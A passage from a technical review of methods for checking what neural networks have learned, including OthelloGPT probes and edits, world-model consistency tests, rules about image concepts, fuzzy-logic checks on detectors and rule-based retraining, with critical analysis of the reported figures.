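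The edits are also imperfect. When several patterns occurred together, GPT-4o removed them all at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each one. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time from the comments, one of the ten patterns no longer passed for BERT. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. The method does not work for patterns that nobody can write as a short program, such as a writer's style.

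As a further check on the sentence task, Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT to rely less on the confirmed patterns and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which word overlap is often misleading. Its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, which supports the conclusion that the original network had been using overlap as a shortcut.

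## What do the checks find when the rules of the task are known?

Board games are good for testing the checks themselves because the rules determine the required concepts and a program can label them without error. Researchers have tried most of the checks on OthelloGPT, a small network that learned Othello only from lists of moves. Unlike AlphaZero, which receives the board as input, OthelloGPT has to infer the board from the moves.

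Two players play Othello on an 8 by 8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie between the new disc and another of the player's discs in a row, column or diagonal. The player then turns over the trapped discs to change their colour. A player without a legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

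The required concepts are therefore whose turn it is and whether each square is empty, black or white, with one small exception. Late in a game, some discs can no longer affect any legal move, so a network could stop representing their colour without making a mistake.

### Finding the board in the activations

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built OthelloGPT as a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They treated each move as a word and each game as a sentence. The network has eight layers and keeps a list of 512 activations for every move. Each layer updates this list, first with information from earlier moves and then with the output of 2,048 neurons. The network's only task is to predict the next move.

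Li and colleagues trained one version of the model on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the random-game version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still 0.02% when they left out every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

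They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. The table shows the error rate at the best layer. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the probe in this experiment, which has a hidden layer, might compute the board itself rather than read it from the network's activations. But the same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, so training had evidently made the board much easier to read. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board nonlinearly.

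The labels turned out to be the problem. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, noticed a neuron that responded to white on square D1 and black on E2 at odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours at even-numbered moves. The network predicts moves for both players, and it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Suppose one direction in the activation space has the value +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs":

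| Disc on the square | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | −1 |
| White | −1 | +1 |

A linear probe for "black" would have to give a positive result for +1 ("mine") when Black is to move and for −1 ("theirs") when White is. No single weight can do that, and adding a second direction for whose turn it is doesn't help, because a weighted sum can't detect whether two signs match. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" are over 99% accurate from layer 4 onwards.

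If researchers had tried only linear probes for black and white, they could easily have concluded that a network that played almost perfectly had hardly learned the board.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board by changing one square in its activations. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from a white disc on E6 to a black one. They did this from a middle layer onwards, because later layers would otherwise have restored information about the old board. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

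In 1,000 positions from possible games, the edit reduced the average number of prediction errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised moves for impossible boards, so this is very good evidence that it works out legal moves from the board it encodes.

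Nanda made a simpler edit by reversing the sign of the activations along a linear probe's direction. The predicted moves again changed to match the edited board, but he tried this only on individual cases, and it needed some tuning. Singh and colleagues checked whether the network keeps a second copy of the board. They removed the probe's directions for each square from the activations at layer 5 and trained new probes on the rest. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the same as guessing among three labels, so there is probably no second copy that a linear probe could read at that layer.

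### One tree for each neuron

The edits don't show how the network gets from a board to a list of legal moves. Singh and colleagues studied this step by training decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the true state of the game, whereas the trees in earlier sections predict the network's answer from its activations. The questions in these trees are therefore about features of the game that already have names.

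Each tree could choose from 320 yes/no features, which record whether each square is mine, theirs or empty, whether the last move was there, and whether that move turned over the square's disc. Singh and colleagues trained the trees on 6,000 games and allowed at most four questions on any path. In layer 5 (the sixth, counting from 0), the trees for 913 of the 2,048 neurons had an R² above 0.7. Sparse linear models and an older method for learning rules did worse. Trees with an R² above 0.7 can still leave up to 30% of the variation in a neuron's activation unexplained, so they describe some neurons only roughly.

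Nanda had already worked out a likely rule for one neuron in this layer from its input weights:

C0 empty ∧ D1 theirs ∧ E2 mine

Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, so the three squares are neighbours on a diagonal. A disc on C0 would trap the opponent's disc on D1 against the player's own disc on E2, which makes the move legal. It could also trap two discs, on D1 and E2, against one on F3. A tree for a neuron that responds in both cases could have these questions:

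1. Is C0 empty? If not, the neuron is off.
2. Is D1 theirs? If not, the neuron is off.
3. Is E2 theirs?
4. If so, is F3 mine? If not, is E2 mine? In either case, "yes" means that the neuron is on.

To turn a tree into a rule, Singh and colleagues sort its end points into "on" and "off" by the activation they predict. The conditions on each path to an "on" end point form one clause, and the neuron should be on if any clause is true:

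(C0 empty ∧ D1 theirs ∧ E2 mine) ∨ (C0 empty ∧ D1 theirs ∧ E2 theirs ∧ F3 mine)

They also simplify the clauses. For example, if a path establishes that E2 is neither "theirs" nor "empty", they shorten this to "E2 mine". Their software can then look up the neurons whose rules a given board pattern satisfies.

The diagonal from C0 is long enough to trap three or four discs, but those cases need five or six conditions. A tree with four questions can't represent them exactly, so it would fit a neuron imperfectly even if the neuron followed the rules of Othello without exception. A low R² is therefore weak evidence that a neuron doesn't follow a rule.

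### Replacing and removing the neurons

To test the trees, Singh and colleagues replaced every neuron above the 0.7 cut-off with the output of its tree, in several layers at once. The network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy, and its probabilities changed little. Setting the same neurons to zero or to their average activation did much more damage, especially in layers 5 and 6.

This is better evidence than a fidelity score, because the later layers had to use the trees' outputs. However, a program gave the trees the true board. If the network had encoded a square wrongly, its neurons would have used the wrong board, so replacing them with trees could hide some of the network's mistakes.

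They also tested whether particular neurons carry out particular rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns of three squares that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They randomly picked one pattern as the target and the other as the control, then zeroed the neurons that respond to the target. If the trees are right, the move's probability should fall in positions with only the target pattern but not in positions with only the control pattern.

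| Effect on the move's probability | Target, all 60 squares | Control, all 60 squares | Target, 48 outer squares | Control, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The strength of the result depends on the measure. Across all squares, the average probability fell less than twice as much for the target as for the control. Outside the centre, near-total losses were ten times as common for the target, but Singh and colleagues added that calculation after finding poor results near the centre, so the fourfold difference across all 60 squares is the safer figure.

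Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than 1% of its original probability in 92% of the target positions. Other parts of the network must also contribute to predicting the move, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. The falls in the control positions are less surprising, because a neuron whose rule has several clauses may respond to both patterns.

Almost none of this shows in the accuracy, which stayed above 99%. The network learned from random games, so it gives each legal move about the same probability. If there are ten legal moves, the probability of one can fall from 10% to 1% and still be higher than that of any illegal move.

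### Trees for sparse features

More than half the neurons in layer 5 had no tree above the cut-off. This may be because a neuron can serve several unrelated concepts. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore fitted trees to sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons.

Zhang used a six-layer network that plays on a 6 by 6 board, and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a transcoder for each layer. A transcoder uses sparse features to reproduce the calculation that a layer's neurons perform. For each feature in these two sparse models, Zhang trained a decision tree of up to ten levels to predict whether the feature was active, using about 700 yes/no descriptions of the game. The table shows the percentage of features whose tree had an F1 score above 0.99.

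| Sparse model | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 58.1 | 16.7 | 10.4 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 35.8 | 28.2 | 20.7 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 6.8 |

Some of the best-explained features only repeat the input. One stays active until someone plays on square 8, so a decision tree given the earlier moves can predict it with one question. Features in later layers, where the network has to combine squares into legal moves, are much harder to describe. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025), which applied sparse autoencoders to OthelloGPT, similarly found fixed properties such as the board's edges in early layers and changes to the discs in deeper ones.

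For 13% of the transcoder features and 20% of the autoencoder features, neither a single tree nor a random forest reached an F1 score of 0.9. Zhang concludes that the 700 descriptions lack the concepts these features stand for. The rules of Othello determine what information about the board the network needs and which moves are legal, but they don't determine how the network gets from one to the other, so someone still has to guess what the intermediate steps might be.

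Zhang also argues that sparse features are easier to explain than neurons, because Singh and colleagues reached an R² of only about 0.8. That figure is hard to compare with Zhang's. Zhang's trees were deeper, could use more descriptions and only had to predict whether a feature was active, not how strongly. They were also trained on equal numbers of positions with the feature active and inactive. If the test positions had the same balance, the scores could overstate how well the trees work for rare features. For example, a tree that detects 99% of active cases and gives false alarms in 1% of inactive ones has an F1 score of 0.99 on balanced data. But if the feature is active in only 1% of ordinary positions, half of the tree's alarms are false.

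To check whether the network uses the features, Zhang edited some of them in a single game. In one position, the last move was on square 32, and Zhang swapped two first-layer features so that the activations indicated square 18 instead. The total probability of the moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the one move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

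An edit in layer 4 worked less well. Zhang switched off nine features that indicated an opponent's disc on square 8. The probability of the move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%, but the probability of the moves that needed the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. The network evidently had other information about the disc. Removing an unrelated feature had almost no effect, but experiments on one game can't show how often such edits work.

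### One algorithm or many local rules?

OthelloGPT almost certainly encodes and uses the board state, but researchers disagree about how it computes that state. A person would update the board after every move. The network has only eight layers, so it can't perform as many as 60 updates in sequence and has to combine evidence from many moves at once.

Zhang finds the results for later layers consistent with the view that the network is "a bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that are usually right. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 1 that appears to follow such a rule: if the last move was on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as theirs. This is correct when the new disc traps B4 and C4 against a disc on D4, but the rule doesn't check any colours. If B4 already belonged to the player who moved, the new disc can't trap C4, and the rule may mark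 C4 wrongly. Other parts of the network must then correct the mistake.

Other evidence points to more general mechanisms. Singh and colleagues cite later work that found circuits for carrying changes of ownership from one move to the next, which their trees can't describe. The code for the board is also quite orderly. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats the square and the owner of its disc as separate concepts that the network combines. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained a probe with this structure that was 99.2% accurate, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary linear probe with almost twice as many weights. The squares therefore seem to share a code for "mine", "theirs" and "empty". This doesn't settle the dispute, because many local rules could write to the same code.

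Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that the models learn the board as well as the moves. Zhang cites them in support of local heuristics, but their conclusion favours the view that the models learn the board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) takes the middle position that OthelloGPT has an internal model of the board but also relies on brittle heuristics.

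The middle view fits the evidence best. For a safety check, the difference matters most in rare board positions, where a collection of local rules may have gaps that a general algorithm would not. The trees can't do much to distinguish the two, because even a perfect algorithm has to check each empty square for lines of trapped discs, so we would expect neurons tied to particular squares in either case. Checking whether the network's few illegal predictions share an unusual arrangement, such as a very long line, would be more informative.

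### The same board reached by different moves

Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board with the same player to move. The legal continuations are then identical, so a model that tracks the board should accept the same continuations after either sequence. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) based a test on this fact that doesn't use the model's activations.

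They first showed why a model that predicts legal moves may not have learned the game. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that always gives every column the same probability predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it has no information about the board. It can predict an illegal move only after a column fills up, so a test has to look many moves ahead.

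For Othello, Vafa and colleagues took boards that at least two random games had reached by different moves. They generated 30 continuations after one sequence of moves and checked whether the model also gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the other sequence. If any move fell short, the model failed on that pair of sequences. In a second test, they took two different boards and looked for continuations that were possible from the first but not the second. Precision is the share of the differences the model shows between the boards that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that the model shows.

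| Version of OthelloGPT | Same board | Different boards, precision | Different boards, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The version trained on random games passed almost perfectly, which agrees with the results from the probes and edits. The championship version did not treat identical boards as the same state.

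The failure may be less complete than a score of 0.00 suggests. Thirty continuations of 40 moves add up to 1,200 moves, and a model with an independent 99.9% chance of being consistent on each move would still fail about 70% of the time. The 1% threshold also puts the championship version at a disadvantage. A model of random play gives legal moves a probability far above 1% and illegal moves almost none, but a model of expert play gives many legal moves a low probability because experts avoid them. A small change can push such a move across the threshold. The test boards also came from random games, which look unlike championship play.

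In a second experiment that depends only on the rules, Vafa and colleagues let each version play whole games but sometimes replaced its move with another legal one. With no replacements, both versions always produced legal games. When each move had a 10% chance of replacement, the random-game version still produced legal games 97% of the time, but the championship version did so only 5% of the time.

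This collapse is roughly what we would expect from Li and colleagues' results. A model whose top choice is illegal 5.17% of the time on unfamiliar games would get through 60 moves without an illegal move in only about 4% of games, if its errors were independent. The championship version probably did well without replacements because its own top choices kept it in familiar positions. It was also trained on less than 1% as many games as the other version, so we can't tell whether expert play or the shortage of data caused the collapse.

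The clearest conflict between probes and these tests came from transformers that Vafa and colleagues trained on directions for journeys through Manhattan. In one trained on random routes, a linear probe identified the current intersection with 99% accuracy, and nearly all the predicted turns were legal. Yet in half of the cases where two routes led to the same place, the model did not accept the same continuations after both. A transformer trained on shortest routes gave valid directions 99% of the time, but only 69% of the time when each turn had a 1% chance of being a random detour. The 91% accuracy of its probe would not have revealed this weakness.

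### Can the activations reveal an illegal move?

Cao and colleagues examined what happens in the version trained on random games when a move breaks the rules. They distinguished three violations: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any pieces, and playing a move that would be legal only for the opponent. Of 1,000 games the network generated, 885 contained only legal moves.

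They then replaced one move in ordinary games with an illegal one. Linear probes on layer 5 separated the illegal moves from legal ones with an AUC of 0.94. A second probe classified moves as legal or as one of the three violations. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and was least accurate on occupied squares.

The network trained only on legal games, so it never had to recognise that an illegal move had been played. The probe may instead detect something that normally follows a legal move. Every legal move turns over at least one disc, and OthelloGPT encodes which discs have just turned over, so the probe could identify many illegal moves from the fact that no disc turned over.

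These probes need labelled violations, which are hard to get for most tasks. Cao and colleagues therefore also built a detector that needs only a supply of legal games. It measures how far the activations move from one move of the game to the next:

d_t = |z_t − z_(t−1)|

Here z_t is the list of activations at move t. Each step's score is the number of standard deviations by which it is shorter than the average step at that point in a legal game, so an unusually short step gets a high score. The detector compares the average score of the suspected move and the three after it with the average score of the four moves before it. A large increase suggests a violation.

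The detector had an AUROC of 0.68 for illegal moves overall, 0.76 for moves that trapped nothing and 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. When Cao and colleagues measured the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder instead, the overall AUROC rose to 0.75. That was the best result from eight autoencoders, so it may be slightly too high.

The detector does better than chance but is far too weak to use as an alarm. At the threshold chosen for the original activations, it caught 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of legal ones. In the games the network generated, about two moves in a thousand were the first illegal move of a game. At that rate, among 10,000 moves the detector would catch about 13 of the 20 violations and raise more than 3,000 false alarms.

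The detector may do even worse on the network's own mistakes, because it was tested on illegal moves that Cao and colleagues chose. When the network predicts an illegal move, it may have encoded the board wrongly. The move could then be legal on the encoded board and leave no unusual step in the activations. The 115 generated games that contained a violation would be a good test of this. A separate problem with the original test is that Cao and colleagues kept the rest of each game unchanged, so some later moves no longer fitted the board, and the detector's score includes three of them.

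## Can the checks test rules about objects in images?

In Othello, a program can compute the true state of every square. No such program exists for photographs, so researchers depend on probes and on the human labels used to train them. When a rule about legs or noses fails, the fault could be in the network, a probe or the rule itself.

### Faces with the parts in the wrong place

Most concept trees test only whether a concept is present, so they can't separate two images that contain the same parts in different places. In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2020) made a set of such images, called the Picasso dataset. They started with photographs of faces, covered the eyes, nose and mouth with a skin-like texture, and pasted in features cut from the same collection. The features are in the right places in half of the collages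 and mixed up in the other half. Since both halves contain pasted features, a network can't separate them by traces of the pasting.

They retrained AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 on 18,002 collages. Each network then classified more than 99% of 1,998 test collages correctly. To describe a network's decisions as rules, they took four steps:

1. They trained Net2Vec-style probes for eyes, nose and mouth, averaged the concept vectors from several training runs, and used them to mark each part in the image.
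2. They kept the largest connected region for the nose and the mouth, and the two largest for the eyes. The midpoint of each region became the position of that part.
3. They turned the positions into relations such as "above" and "left of". One part is above another if it is higher up and the sideways distance is at most twice the vertical distance.
4. They gave the relations to Aleph, a program that learns logical rules from examples.

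For example, if an eye is 40 pixels higher than the nose and 30 pixels to its left, it is both above the nose and left of it. Aleph starts with one face, turns everything that is true of it into a very specific rule, and drops conditions to find a more general one. It then sets aside the faces that the rule covers and repeats the process with the rest. Rabold and colleagues used the network's answers as labels, so the rules describe the network's decisions. They chose 100 collages, 50 per answer, favouring those the network was least certain about.

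For VGG16, Aleph found one rule:

nose above mouth ∧ another part above nose ⇒ correct face

The other part can only be an eye. The rule agreed with VGG16 on 99.60% of the test collages. ResNeXt-50 had the same rule, with 99.75% agreement. The rule for AlexNet requires a third part that is above both the nose and the mouth and to the left of the nose, but it does not require the nose to be above the mouth. Its agreement was 99.05%.

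We can't conclude that AlexNet ignores whether the nose is above the mouth. All three networks are over 99% accurate, so both rules must select nearly the same collages. If the parts only swap places, two eyes, a nose and a mouth can fill the four places in 12 ways, and only the correct arrangement satisfies the VGG16 rule. The rule is then a short description of the correct labels, so the output of any accurate network would match it. This includes a network that detected a nose in the middle of the image and a mouth near the bottom, without comparing their positions. Moving all four features together to another part of the image would help show whether a network compares the parts' positions or relies on where each one is in the image.

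*COCOLogic-V2* (2026) found a similar problem with ordinary photographs. Models that classify images by their concepts could separate images that satisfy a logical rule from ones that clearly break it, but they had not learned the rule. The benchmark showed this with images that nearly satisfy the rule.

VGG16 and its rule disagreed on about eight collages. The probes could be responsible, because their set IoU was only about 0.23 to 0.35, though a mask with a low IoU can still give the right position. For example, a mask twice as wide and twice as high as the nose has an IoU of only 0.25, but if it is centred on the nose, its midpoint is right. Rabold and colleagues made the collages themselves, so the true positions should be available. If the rule still disagreed with VGG16 when applied to those positions, the probes would not be the cause.

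*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) reused the Picasso faces to develop a successor called CoReX. It treats the filters that contribute most to an answer as concepts, so it doesn't need labelled masks. CoReX also includes an ablation that sets the filters named in the learned rules to zero and measures how much the network's performance falls. The ablation is better evidence of use than agreement is, but it tests the parts and not their arrangement. For example, one rule for distinguishing teapots from vases is that the spout is to the right of the handle. Removing the spout filter could show that the network uses spouts, but not that it uses which side of the handle they are on. Mirroring the photographs would test that, and would also show that the rule only suits teapots facing one way.

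### The same body part at different sizes

A pedestrian detector should recognise a leg whether the person is near or far away. In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) tested whether networks represent body parts in the same way at different sizes. The tests covered the concepts of legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in AlexNet, VGG16 and Mask R-CNN, a much larger object detector.

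The photographs came from MS COCO, a collection in which annotators had marked people's joints. Schwalbe estimated each person's height in the image from the distances between joints, using standard body proportions. A limb that points towards the camera looks too short, so she used the largest estimate. She then sorted the people into "far" (20–38% of the image's height), "middle" (38–71%) and "close" (71–133%, which includes people who don't fit in the frame).

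The original Net2Vec did badly on body parts. Its average set IoU was below 0.05, a score a probe can get by marking every pixel. Schwalbe fixed this mainly by changing the loss and the training settings. She also dropped the threshold that keeps only the top 0.5% of activations, because it made no difference to the results.

She made three comparisons. In the first, a probe trained on all sizes had lower scores for smaller people, but the differences were no larger than she expected from the way the score is calculated. The same error lowers set IoU more for a small object than for a large one. If a probe marks a leg two pixels too far to the left, the IoU is 18/22, or 0.82, for a leg 20 pixels wide and 8/12, or 0.67, for a leg 10 pixels wide.

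Second, she trained separate probes for each size. If a network had a special representation for distant legs, a probe trained only on distant legs should find them better than a general probe does. Some of the specialised probes did worse than the general one. Each size had more than 10,000 labelled people for training, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain this. This is good evidence that the sizes share at least part of their representation.

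Third, she compared the concept vectors. In the best layers, each single-size vector had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the general vector for all sizes, and the "far" vector was the least similar. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The "far" and "close" vectors could each be that far from the general vector and still be at right angles to each other. The general probe was also trained on images of every size, so some similarity was likely anyway. Comparing "far" directly with "close" would be more informative.

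Schwalbe concluded that the networks represent body parts mostly the same way at all sizes. That may not hold for other concepts, since Mikriukov and colleagues later found that "car" can split into separate groups for nearby and distant cars. Schwalbe's test also left out people smaller than 20% of the image's height, and most pedestrians are that small when they first appear in a car's camera.

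A low score for distant hands on this test would be hard to explain, because it could come from the network, the coarse activation map or the labels, which marked a hand as a dot at the wrist. Shrinking the same photographs would at least ensure that the near and distant people differed only in size.

### Body parts without a person

Mask R-CNN also appears in a test of a rule that connects concepts with a detector's answers. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, required every visible body part to belong to a detected person. At each pixel, the rule is

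body part → person

"Body part" is true if any of five probes (for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles) responds. "Person" is true if the pixel lies inside a box the detector drew around a person. The rule fails when, for example, a probe detects a leg from the detector's activations but the detector misses the person.

Probes and detectors output numbers between 0 and 1, and rounding these to "true" or "false" loses information. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore used fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. In one of the versions they tried, "or" and "implies" are

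a ∨ b = a + b − ab

a → b = 1 − a + ab

Suppose that at one pixel the leg probe outputs 0.8, the ankle probe 0.5 and the others 0. The truth value of "body part" is then

0.8 + 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9

If the detector's score for a person there is only 0.2, the truth value of the rule is

1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

With a score of 0.95, the truth value would be about 0.96. The alarm is 1 minus the truth value, so it is 0.72 in the first case and 0.04 in the second.

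Fuzzy logic gives the rule a truth value of 0.74 when the body-part value is 0.51 and the person score is 0.49, and 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Ordinary logic with a cut-off at 0.5 would treat the two cases as equally bad failures. Fuzzy logic helped mainly when nobody had tuned the alarm threshold. For EfficientDet D1, a smaller detector, it raised the F1 score from 0.42 to as much as 0.59 at the default threshold. When each version used its best threshold, the gain was less than 0.01.

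To judge whole images, Schwalbe and colleagues averaged the alarm over every 33-by-33-pixel square, about the size of a typical head, and took the highest average. They counted an image as faulty if, according to the labelled boxes around people, the detector had missed at least half the pixels in such a square.

The paper reports two possible settings for EfficientDet. The strict setting found at least 10% of the faulty images, and at least 95% of its alarms were right. The lenient setting found at least 98% of the faulty images, and at least 60% of its alarms were right.

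The second result looks much better, but its value depends on the share of images that were faulty. The paper gives 27.7%, which can't be right for EfficientDet. At that share, the lenient alarm would wrongly flag only about 18 of the 72 sound images in every 100. It would then rank a random faulty image above a random sound one at least 73% of the time, but the reported AUC, which measures this rate, is only 0.70. The share must have been higher, and the other scores would fit one near 58%. In that case, flagging every image would find all the faults and be right 58% of the time, which is almost as good as the second result.

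The figure of 27.7% does fit the results for Mask R-CNN, where the best F1 score was 0.47 and an alarm on every image would score 0.43. So this one rule is a poor general alarm for whole images, but its strongest violations are good for choosing images to inspect. In the worst cases, Schwalbe and colleagues found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. When an object in front of a person split their visible body in two, Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around them.

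They also compared the detectors by averaging the truth value over all pixels. In one version of the logic, Mask R-CNN, the better detector, scored 0.991 and EfficientDet scored 0.977. Both scores are high largely because most pixels show no body part, and the rule holds automatically at those pixels. For the same reason, a detector with no trace of legs in its activations would never break the rule for legs, no matter how many people it missed.

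When the rule fails, the probes are a likely cause. On EfficientDet, their set IoU ranged from 0.06 for ankles to 0.30 for eyes. Schwalbe and colleagues also found that Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. If the leg probe responds to a dog's leg and the detector correctly detects no person, the rule fails even though the detector is right. A puppet could break the rule even with perfect probes, because its arm doesn't belong to a person.

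We can use a label to determine whether the image contains a person. If it does, and the probe responded to the person's leg, we can tell roughly where the detector went wrong. Its activations contained information about the leg, but the later layers didn't turn that into a detection.

Retraining the probes on different data can also help to find the fault. If a weakness disappears, the original concept dataset caused it, and if it remains, the network's own representation is the more likely cause. In the 2025 study of backgrounds, Schwalbe and colleagues tested probes on seven networks and found, for example, that the IoU for street signs was about 10% lower on roads than on an average background. They then trained new probes on objects with random backgrounds, which removed part of the background bias, so at least that part did not come from the networks.

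Another approach is to take account of probe errors when scoring a rule. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) does this for rules written by experts, using measured error rates and the frequency of each concept. Suppose legs appear in 10% of image regions, and a probe detects 80% of them but also responds in 10% of the regions without legs. When it reports a leg, the chance that there is one is only

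0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) = 0.47

An alarm that depends on this report should be correspondingly weak.

### Searching for inputs that break a rule

A network may follow a rule on every ordinary photograph but break it on slightly different ones. In a 2025 position paper, Dankworth and colleagues proposed searching for small changes to an image that make a rule fail. They used the term "concept-based properties" for rules that link probe outputs with a network's answer. In 2026, they ran experiments on traffic signs to test whether retraining a network on the changed images improves it.

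A standard robustness test looks for any small change that makes the network's answer wrong. The table contrasts this with testing the two conditions for a stop sign. Each row starts from a picture of a stop sign that the network classified correctly.

| Probes after the change | Answer after the change | Standard test | Red and octagonal ⇒ stop sign | Not octagonal ⇒ not stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
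| Red, octagonal | other sign | failed | broken | holds |
| Octagonal, not red | other sign | failed | holds | holds |
| Red, not octagonal | stop sign | passed | holds | broken |

In the second row, the answer is wrong but consistent with the probe outputs. In the third, the answer is right even though the octagon probe no longer responds, which a standard test would miss.

Dankworth and colleagues retrained each network on equal numbers of original and changed images. They compared changes that broke the rules with changes from a standard robustness test. As a control, they also used changes that made the networks follow the rules more often. The table shows F1 scores on the original photographs for the networks that were first trained on signs with coloured squares.

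| Network | Before retraining | Standard changes | Rule-breaking changes | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

All three kinds of retraining removed most of the dependence on the square, so most of the improvement did not come from the rules. None of them was compared with the same amount of extra training on unchanged images. Rule-breaking changes did slightly better than standard ones for three of the networks, but for ResNet-8 the 2-point difference is smaller than the 4 to 5 point variation between training runs. ResNet-8 and the vision transformer also did slightly better with rule-breaking changes when they had never seen the squares, so the advantage may have little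 to do with removing a shortcut.

Retraining on rule-breaking changes also made the networks more robust to standard changes, though usually less than retraining on standard changes did. The vision transformer with ordinary training scored 0 on images with standard changes. Retraining on rule-breaking changes raised this to 0.69, and retraining on standard changes raised it to 0.87.

Poor probes probably caused many of the rule violations. In these experiments, the rule for stop signs also required the STOP lettering, and the vision transformer's probe for the lettering had an F1 score of only 0.20. The fuzzy logic used here gives an "and" condition the lowest value among its parts. If the probes output 0.99 for "red", 0.98 for "octagonal" and 0.1 for the lettering, the condition has a value of 0.1. A network that correctly answers "stop sign" is then counted as breaking the rule because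 of one poor probe.

LeNet-5 with ordinary training still correctly classified about 31% of the images with rule-breaking changes. If a rule failed on one of these correctly classified images, at least one probe must have been wrong about the sign. The probe could be defective, or the change could have altered how the network encodes the sign. A second probe, trained on different images, would help distinguish these cases.

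The problem is easier in computer code, because some changes are certain to preserve the concepts. Renaming a function can't remove a check on the size of its input. Dankworth and colleagues used such changes with a small language model that looks for security flaws. Retraining on standard changes lowered the model's average F1 score from 0.57 to 0.42, while retraining on rule-breaking changes raised it to 0.59, a gain no larger than the variation between runs.

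The retraining created another problem with the image probes, because Dankworth and colleagues kept them fixed while the networks changed. After LeNet-5 had learned from signs with squares, retraining it on rule-breaking changes raised its F1 score from 0.52 to 0.97, but the score of its octagon probe fell from 0.97 to 0.42. Someone testing the improved network with the old probe could mistake the probe's errors for rule violations by the network, so each retrained network needs new probes.

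## Can the checks be run on large models without hand-made labels?

Net2Vec depends on hand-made masks. Broden has these for only 682 concepts, and large networks probably encode many more. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of the image network CLIP into 30,000 features. Even if only a tenth of these are separate concepts, that is over four times as many as Broden covers.

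CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images paired with text, can also help avoid the need for hand-made labels. One part of the model turns an image into a vector, another does the same for a phrase, and training gives matching pairs similar vectors. The cosine similarity between the vectors for a photograph and the word "octagonal" therefore indicates how well the word describes the photograph.

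### Machine-made labels and machine-made names

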